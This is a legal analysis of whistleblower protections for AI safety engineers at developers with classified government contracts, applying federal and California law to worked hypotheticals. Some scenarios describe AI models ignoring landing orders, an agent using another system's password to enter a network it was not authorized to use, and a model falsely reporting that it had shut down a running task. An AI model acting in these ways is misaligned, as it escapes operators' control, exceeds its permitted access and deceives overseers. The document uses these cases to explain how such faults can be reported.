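These decisions interpret the law for federal employees, so they do not bind a court hearing a contractor's case. But the contractor laws use the same phrase, and a judge or inspector general would probably start from the same factors. Those factors favor an engineer who reports a fault that testers have already seen. For example, a report that a model ignored stop commands in named tests resembles the statement about parkway accidents. A warning that a model might someday become uncontrollable is closer to the unprotected prediction. Many of the dangers that most worry AI safety staff have not happened yet, so under this case law reports about them are less likely to be protected.

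### When a rule forbids the disclosure

An agency can make a dangerous but lawful practice harder to report by adopting a rule that keeps the facts confidential. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) limits the effect of such rules.

In July 2003, the government warned of a possible al Qaeda hijacking plot, and a few days later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) canceled overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal based there, thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015). He told a reporter, and the TSA later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

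The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect a disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". A TSA regulation prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Court held, 7 to 2, that a regulation is not "law" in this clause. The Court reasoned that an agency could otherwise insulate itself from the Act by issuing a regulation against all whistleblowing, according to Justia's summary of *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). The government also relied on the statute behind the regulation, but the Court read it as authorizing the TSA to make rules, not as prohibiting anything itself. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, dissented because she read the statute as requiring the TSA to prohibit such disclosures.

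MacLean's victory does not extend to classified information. For disclosures like his, the same provision of the Act also excludes information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. An engineer who gave a reporter a classified test result would fall under that exclusion and could face prosecution.

The decision is more useful for sensitive but unclassified material, such as test reports that agency rules restrict. It does not apply directly to company staff, but an engineer could use its reasoning if her employer argued that an agency rule had removed her report's protection. That reasoning would be harder to use under section 3234 or S. 1792, which protect only "lawful" disclosures or acts. The Court relied on the contrast within one statute between "law" and "law, rule, or regulation", and a judge might decide that breaking a valid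 regulation is unlawful in the ordinary sense.

### What the employee must believe

The reprisal laws do not require the employee to be right. In Chambers's case, the Federal Circuit asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The court counted Chambers's expertise in public safety in her favor. A safety engineer's expertise should also help her, but a document she could easily have found showing that the fault she reported had been fixed would count against her.

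SB 53's "reasonable cause to believe" is a similar standard, but the employee must have grounds to believe something more specific. She needs reason to think that the danger results from a catastrophic risk, which is defined partly by a minimum number of casualties, a single incident and a listed kind of model behavior. LawAI worries that this will deter reporting, because nobody can calculate the exact harm from a new kind of risk. Under the Senate bill, S. 1792, she must reasonably believe that the conduct is an AI violation or a security vulnerability.

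The urgent-concern procedure has no reasonable-belief standard for the person who files. An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a problem is serious, or that it concerns an intelligence activity, has no right to have her complaint treated as urgent, though her reasonable belief can still protect her from reprisal.

### A 2 percent chance of 40 deaths, or of 400

Suppose an AI company adapts its general-purpose model to fly surveillance drones for an intelligence agency. The model ignored an order to land in 5 of 200 tests. The company's own evaluators estimate a 2 percent chance that a drone will hit a small airliner in the first year and kill 40 people. In a second version, the drones cross the routes of larger jets, and there is a 2 percent chance of 400 deaths. No law or contract term forbids the flights. The company has told the agency about the estimate, and officials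 have decided to go ahead. An engineer on the company's safety staff in San Francisco wants to report the danger. Let us assume for now that she chooses a recipient whom each law allows.

Multiplying probability by deaths gives an average of 0.8 deaths in the first version and 8 in the second, but none of the laws uses that calculation.

**The reprisal laws.** Her strongest evidence is the five ignored orders, because they show a specific, existing fault. The possible harm is grave and could come within a year. Likelihood is harder to establish, since the company can argue that a 2 percent chance is what the Federal Circuit meant by "improbable conditions". She can answer with the Senate committee's example of the reactor engineer. The committee expected the law to protect a report about an inadequate cooling system, even though such a system may also run for years without an accident. If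 the flights continued for ten years at the same annual risk, the chance of at least one such collision would reach about 18 percent.

The court set no minimum probability, so she probably qualifies in both versions. The higher death toll makes the danger more substantial, but 40 deaths are already substantial, and the court did not say whether graver harm can make up for lower likelihood. She should include the test results as well as the percentage, because the percentage alone could look like the prediction that failed in Chambers's case.

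Under the urgent-concern procedure, the inspector general does not have to apply a casualty threshold or a minimum probability. A surveillance drone that ignores orders to land is a deficiency in the operation of an intelligence activity, and it is hard to call minor when it could kill 40 people. The inspector general would also have to find that it is a matter of national security. That is less obvious when the risk is to airline passengers, though a collision could expose the program. The larger obstacle, whether 40 or 400 people could die, is that officials know the risk and have accepted it, so the inspector general might call the complaint a difference of opinion on policy.

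**SB 53.** This is the only test whose outcome could change if the estimated death toll rose from 40 to 400. The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 40 deaths alone fall below it, however likely they are. LawAI makes the same point about a risk of 49 deaths, and contrasts SB 53 with New York law, which covers significant harm to even one person. The engineer should check whether the estimate includes people on the ground, since 40 passengers killed and 11 residents badly hurt by debris would be enough. A model with a 2 percent chance of killing about 40 people could also have a smaller but real chance of killing more than 50.

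The 400 deaths meet the threshold if one collision causes them. If ten collisions killed 40 people each, no single incident would qualify, a weakness that LawAI also identifies. The engineer must also show that the risk is "foreseeable and material". The evaluators foresaw it, but the Act doesn't define "material". A company would have trouble persuading a jury that a 2 percent chance of 400 deaths is immaterial, though it could also cite the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The model's refusal to land fits the category of evading its user's control.

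S. 1792, the pending bill, has no casualty threshold, so both versions could qualify. It covers danger that AI "may pose", which helps when the probability is low, but the danger must be "substantial and specific", and courts would probably apply the factors from Chambers's case. The employee would also have to show that the company failed to respond appropriately. The company could argue that reporting the estimate to its customer was an appropriate response, but she would have a good answer if it had done nothing to make the model obey landing orders. The bill's separate category for security vulnerabilities probably doesn't help her, since the fault concerns flight control rather than theft of the model.

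### Where policy disagreement ends

Congress excluded "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters" from urgent concerns, and there are good reasons for some such exclusion. Officials who answer to the president and Congress must decide which risks are worth taking. The Federal Circuit acknowledged that almost any decision about police funding could be said to create a danger, because money spent on one patrol is unavailable for another. Without an exclusion, anyone who lost an argument inside an agency could reopen it as a complaint, and inspectors general, who have 14 days to assess each one, would have less time for reports of hidden faults. Each complaint about a classified program also gives more people access to its secrets.

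A broad exclusion for policy choices is harder to justify for AI than for most subjects. Where no rule sets an acceptable level of risk, deploying a dangerous model is nearly always a policy choice, and officials could describe any known defect as a risk they had decided to accept. The public cannot debate a choice that officials have classified, so the intelligence committees may be the only outsiders able to question it. In *MacLean*, the Supreme Court worried about agencies using their own rules to escape the whistleblower law, and an agency that relabeled a danger as policy would escape it in much the same way.

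The Chambers decisions suggest a workable test based on what the employee reports, not on whether an official made a choice. The Federal Circuit held that a statement can disclose a danger even if it also expresses disagreement with a policy. But it did not protect Chambers's disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, because the budget figure itself did not reveal a danger. On the same reasoning, an engineer who writes that AI should never fly drones near airliners is stating a policy view. But she is reporting a danger if she writes that this model ignored five landing orders and will share a route with passenger jets next month, even though she also thinks the flights should stop.

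Congress adopted a similar rule for federal employees in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. A communication about a lawful policy decision can be protected if the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of a listed wrong or of a substantial and specific danger. If courts read the contractor laws in the same way, DeVine's statement that intelligence whistleblower protections do not apply to policy disputes is too simple for reports of danger.

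The urgent-concern definition is harder to meet because its text excludes differences of opinion and makes no exception for danger. The engineer can argue that five ignored landing orders are facts rather than opinions. The inspector general could accept that and still decide that the only dispute is over whether a 2 percent risk is worth taking. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the 2012 exception to the definition, so that a specific danger remained reportable even after an official had approved it.

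## What may the employee disclose, and to whom?

A cleared employee may give classified facts to people who need them for their work on the same project, to an inspector general, and, through the ICWPA procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. She may give almost everyone else only an unclassified version of her concern. No statute protects an employee who gives classified information to the press.

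The table assumes that the employee works in California, is a covered employee of a frontier developer, and is reporting something the named law protects, such as a violation or a specific danger to the public. Section 3234 applies to intelligence contracts, and Sections 4701 and 4712 apply to other defense and civilian contracts. Section 1102.5, California's older law, covers only reports of violations.

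| Recipient | Classified facts? | Conditions | Unclassified concerns? | Law that protects the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared supervisor | Yes | The supervisor needs the information for the same project | Yes | Section 3234; SB 53; section 1102.5; sections 4701 and 4712 only if the supervisor handles misconduct |
| Company's uncleared directors or internal hotline | No | None | Yes | SB 53, section 1102.5, and sections 4701 and 4712, if the recipient can investigate or correct the problem |
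| Contracting agency's official | Yes | The official's duties require the information | Yes | Section 3234; sections 4701 and 4712 if the official oversees the contract; SB 53 |
| Agency's IG | Yes | Secure means; cleared staff | Yes | Section 3234; sections 4701 and 4712; SB 53 |
| IC IG | Yes | Secure means; the office acts mainly on intelligence programs | Yes | Section 3234; SB 53 |
| Intelligence committees | Yes | The agency head forwards the complaint, or gives directions for direct contact | Yes | Section 3234; sections 4701 and 4712 |
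| Armed services committees | Not on her own initiative | The agency authorizes it | Yes | Sections 4701 and 4712 |
| Another member of Congress | Not on her own initiative | The agency authorizes it | Yes | Sections 4701 and 4712 |
| California attorney general | No | None, unless the federal government grants access | Yes | SB 53; section 1102.5 |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Rarely | The contracting agency has given its staff a need to know | Yes | Probably SB 53; section 1102.5 |
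| Outside evaluator | Rarely | The evaluator is cleared and works on the project | Within her confidentiality agreement | Usually none |
| Private lawyer | Rarely | The government has authorized that lawyer for that case | Yes | No law names lawyers; section 3234 may cover advice on a complaint |
| Press | No | None | Lawful, if her agreements allow it | None |

### Preparing an unclassified version

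A concern is unclassified only if its details reveal nothing classified, either individually or together. Agencies usually list what is classified about a program in a classification guide, and an engineer can check each sentence of a draft against it. If she is still unsure, her nondisclosure agreement requires her to ask an authorized official. Asking may alert the people she is complaining about, so she may prefer to treat the whole matter as classified and take it to an inspector general first.

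The employee who complained about Tulsi Gabbard left compartmented information out of the first narrative because it was unclear who would read it, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). An AI engineer could do the same by identifying the system, the dates and the kind of fault, and leaving the test logs where they are.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives a toll-free number that an employee can call to ask how to file, but an ordinary phone line is not suitable for discussing classified facts. The summary is also out of date. It still counts the 14 days from receipt of the complaint, and it describes broader direct access to the committees than the current code allows.

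### Inspectors general and Congress

The 2024 provision in Title 5 of the U.S. Code that makes a classified disclosure lawful refers to an inspector general "of an element of the intelligence community". That describes the NSA's inspector general but not obviously the Defense Department's, because most of the department is not an intelligence organization. On an ordinary military contract, the engineer should ask the Defense Department inspector general's office for an investigator with the right clearance and a secure way to deliver the information. She then relies on the usual rule that cleared investigators may receive what their duties require. Her nondisclosure agreement preserves her right to report to them.

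Once an employee has filed under the ICWPA, she can tell the intelligence committees that a complaint exists. Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, maintained that the complainant could do only this, without giving details. Whistleblower Aid answered that the statute also contains a separate right to submit the complaint's contents if the inspector general did not find it credible. The text supports that answer. But the second right depends on security directions from the agency head, which the complainant did not have, so in practice Dever's narrower account prevailed.

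A pending bill would address this by requiring inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven days after learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. If that rule had applied in June 2025, the Gabbard complainant could have expected guidance that month.

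### Why a lawyer may need a clearance

Hiring a lawyer does not authorize the lawyer to receive classified information. Attorney-client privilege generally keeps others from forcing the lawyer to reveal what the client said, but it does not establish a need to know. An engineer who describes a classified test to an uncleared lawyer has made an unauthorized disclosure.

Andrew Bakaj, the Gabbard complainant's lawyer, is a former CIA officer, but he confirmed to NBC News that he had not had access to the information in the complaint, according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower Complaint Shakes Intelligence Community Amid Allegations of Wrongdoing*.

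Without the secrets, Bakaj could still set out in his letters when the client filed, what the inspector general decided and how often anyone had asked for directions, and he could argue from the statute. He was less able to judge the complaint itself. Whistleblower Aid wrote that its client understood the complaint differently from how the IC IG had described it. That difference can matter legally, because an inaccurate version opens the direct route to the committees, but a lawyer who has not read the original cannot check the version's accuracy. An AI engineer's lawyer would have the same trouble judging whether test results show a substantial and specific danger.

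A lawyer needs both a clearance and the government's permission to see the classified material in a particular case. Mark Zaid represents the Gabbard complainant and represented the employee behind the 2019 Ukraine complaint. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), he had held a clearance for more than two decades and had received access case by case for about three decades. The court noted that he needed to review and discuss classified material to advise his intelligence and defense clients competently.

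In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke Zaid's clearance. Zaid sued, and that December Judge Amir Ali granted a preliminary injunction. Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025) reported that Ali found the sole reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. Ali thought Zaid was likely to succeed on his free speech, due process and right-to-counsel claims. Zaid later said he had his access back, according to ABA Journal's *Whistleblower lawyer says his security clearance has been restored*.

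The Justice Department appealed. Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) reported the department's argument that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them. The appeals court has since taken up the case, according to Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation*. Even if Zaid wins, he keeps only his eligibility, and the government would still decide whether he needs to know the facts of a given complaint. An agency accused of wrongdoing may therefore have a say in whether the whistleblower's lawyer can learn those facts.

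An employee can usually tell a lawyer who does not yet have access to classified information who employed her, when she made her report, when she lost her job and which office received her complaint, provided that none of these facts is classified. The company's lawyers work for the company, so they are no substitute for her own. No reprisal law lists private lawyers as recipients of disclosures. However, section 3234 in the U.S. Code protects lawful disclosures made "in conjunction with" the exercise of a right to complain or appeal, if they do not unlawfully reveal classified information. A conversation with a lawyer about filing a complaint arguably qualifies.

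### Outside evaluators and the Commerce Department

Some AI companies let outside organizations test their models. These evaluators are usually private bodies, and they can receive classified facts only if an agency has brought them into the project with cleared staff. This limit applies even if an engineer regards an evaluator as the best audience for her concern because its staff would understand the test results.

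Her confidentiality agreement determines which unclassified facts she may share with an evaluator. If she shares more than it permits, SB 53 will not protect her, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. She has one weak argument under the federal contractor laws. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects disclosures to a subcontractor's employee who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. An evaluator that the company hires as a subcontractor might fit, but most evaluators look for faults in models and have no duty to investigate anyone's conduct.

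She has a better option if the company hides a known flaw from the evaluator. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in its risk assessments and may not make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the published account suggests that the evaluator examined a danger the company had concealed, a covered employee can report that to the attorney general.

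The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a government office that evaluates frontier models, so it probably counts as "a federal authority" under SB 53. The Act does not say that the authority must have enforcement power, though the company could object that the center has none. Section 4712 is less helpful because the center isn't an inspector general and its staff qualify only if they oversee the contract in question. Some of them may hold clearances for testing, but that would not entitle them to hear what a model did on a military command's network.

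### The press

An employee may not give classified information to reporters, even if it shows a crime, the danger is real, or her official complaint led to no action. She could be prosecuted for doing so, and no whistleblower law would prevent the company from firing her for it.

Giving a reporter unclassified information is ordinarily not a crime, but it is risky. SB 53, section 1102.5 and the reprisal laws for contractors' staff do not list the press as a recipient of protected disclosures. Teresa Chambers and Robert MacLean, who spoke to reporters, won their cases because the Whistleblower Protection Act covered them as federal employees. The Act does not cover company staff. A company could dismiss an engineer for giving an interview and, depending on what she had signed, sue her for breach of contract. If she has had access to compartmented intelligence, she may also need the government's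 approval before she publishes anything related to it.

If someone else leaks a classified detail and it is published, the employee still may not confirm to a reporter that it is accurate. She can take the matter to an inspector general, since under section 3234 a report does not lose protection merely because the information had already been disclosed.

### A safeguard removed for an intelligence agency

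Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its published safety framework that every frontier model will run with a monitor that stops it from attacking computer networks on its own. The company supplies an intelligence agency with a version without the monitor. An engineer on the company's safety staff in San Francisco learns this from her classified work.

The removal may be legal. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but according to AGORA it must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report on a substantially modified model. If it redacts that report for national security, it has to describe the redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. If the company did none of this and its framework still promises the monitor, the engineer has good reason to think the company has broken SB 53.

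The best recipient for her report is the agency's inspector general or the IC IG. She can use secure means to give either of them the classified details, including who approved the removal and what tests showed. SB 53 protects the report because an inspector general is a federal authority, even though an inspector general doesn't enforce California law. Section 3234 covers violations of federal law, mismanagement and danger to the public, so a breach of a state rule is not enough by itself. To be sure of that section's protection as well, she should describe the matter in those terms.

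She can tell the California attorney general only what is unclassified. Even the fact that an agency received a model without the monitor may be classified. If an unclassified company policy exempts all government versions from the framework, she could report the policy, as long as this doesn't reveal the classified project.

Gaps in protection remain. If the agency's contract required the company to remove the monitor, the contract probably overrides SB 53 on that point. If officials asked for the removal knowing the risk, the inspector general may treat her complaint as a policy disagreement, not an urgent concern. The penalty for breaking the framework is also hard to enforce, because only the attorney general can sue for it and there may be no lawful way to tell the attorney general about the breach.

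### An agent outside its authorized network

Suppose an Army supply command uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, to order spare parts on a Secret network. An engineer at the developer learns from the agent's logs that it used another system's password to enter a network it had no permission to use. Her managers call this a configuration error and do not tell the Army.

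Ordering parts is not an intelligence activity, so she probably cannot use the ICWPA procedure, and section 4701 is the main law that applies. The quickest route is to tell the Army official who manages the contract, who may be able to have the agent disconnected. That official needs to know how the agent behaves, and so can hear the classified details. If she also wants her managers' silence investigated, she can report it to the Defense Department's inspector general. Section 4701 protects both reports if she reasonably believes that the managers' conduct was gross mismanagement of the contract, that they or the company broke a rule related to the contract, or that the agent endangers the public.

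She should not copy the logs to prove her case, but she can give the inspector general their location and dates. If the agent retrieved files from a program she has no access to, she should say that restricted material is involved and wait for instructions before describing it.

Section 4701 also protects a report to the armed services committees, but the employee can give them only an unclassified account, for example that the company failed to report a security incident on an Army contract. Even that statement needs checking for classified information. If the committee then questions the company, the November 2026 order on contractors may require the company to inform the White House.

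A soldier who operates the agent has separate rights. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, nobody may restrict a member of the armed forces from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general. The soldier can also report through the chain of command. The secrecy rules still apply to all of these communications.

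SB 53 would give the engineer little help. The agent did evade its user's control, but a fault in a parts system is unlikely to threaten more than 50 people in one incident.

Her position could also be weaker if the network the agent entered belonged to an intelligence agency that her company also has a contract with. The company could then argue that her report "relates to an activity" of that agency and so falls under section 4701's exclusion for intelligence work. She could answer that the report concerns what an Army system did. That answer would be stronger if she reported how the agent left the Army's network and let investigators establish what it reached.

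### An objection to a lawful use

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to rank foreign phone numbers for surveillance. Its lawyers have approved the program, the model works as the contract requires, and the agency has described it accurately to the intelligence committees. An engineer believes that no machine should make such choices.

No law in the table protects this objection. She has no violation, mismanagement or specific danger to report, and the definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion on policy. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and she is not alleging a catastrophe.

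She can discuss her objection and the classified program with her cleared supervisor or the agency's program manager. She can ask for other work, though none of these laws entitles her to it. Section 1102.5 protects a refusal to take part only if taking part would break the law, so the company could dismiss her for refusing lawful work.

Outside the project, she can tell her representative or an audience that AI should not choose surveillance targets, as long as she doesn't reveal or hint that this program exists. Listeners who know where she works may still take a general opinion as confirmation that it does. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and might help if the company fired her for campaigning on the issue in her own time. But the company would probably argue that it fired her for disloyalty to its business.

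Her position would be different if, for example, officials had told an intelligence committee that a person reviews every ranking when nobody does. She could then report that officials made a false statement to Congress, and include classified details if she went to an inspector general.

She could also file the objection without alleging an urgent concern and then tell the committees that a complaint exists, which might prompt them to ask about it. The inspector general would probably reject the complaint as a policy dispute. Section 3234 protects people who follow the ICWPA procedure, but the company could argue that the procedure doesn't cover such an objection.

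### A flaw that the public model shares

Suppose an engineer testing a developer's commercial model finds that it sometimes reports having shut down a task that it is still running. Her managers postpone a fix. She has seen the same behavior in a Secret version that she also works on for a military command.

Because she learned about the commercial flaw in unclassified work, she may report it to most of the recipients in the table, including the company's hotline, the California attorney general, the Commerce Department's center and any member of Congress. She can describe the commercial version, the tests, the failure rate and her managers' response. She may not say that the Secret version has the same flaw, or use any figure from the classified tests. She can check her report by asking whether a colleague who had never joined the classified project could write it from the same records.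 Dated, unclassified test records would help her prove that she did not take the information from the Secret network.

SB 53 protects her if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe, as the law defines it, or if the company's published risk summary is misleading about the flaw. The company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, so it would matter whether her managers knew about the flaw. AGORA adds another route. California's Office of Emergency Services must let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, which for most categories means that someone has already been harmed. SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't mention that office, but section 1102.5 would cover a report there that the company had broken the law, because the office is a government agency.

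Federal law may protect the disclosure even though the flaw is in a commercial product. Section 4701 requires mismanagement and legal violations to relate to a contract, but its clause on "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" has no such condition. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* words section 4712 similarly. An engineer at a federal contractor could therefore argue that either section protects her when she warns a member of Congress about the public model. A court might still expect some connection with federal work. The exclusion for intelligence contractors should not apply, since she neither found the flaw while serving an intelligence agency nor reported on that agency's activity.

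If the flaw is that the model gives useful answers about nuclear weapon design, she still should not include those answers in an ordinary report, because the government may treat them as Restricted Data even though they came from a commercial product. She also has no protection if she takes her findings to a reporter or publishes them herself.

Reporting the commercial flaw doesn't warn the military command, whose officials may assume that their version is sound. She needs to make a second, classified report to the command's program manager or the Defense Department's inspector general. The classified report can refer to the unclassified one, but the unclassified report must not mention that the classified one exists.
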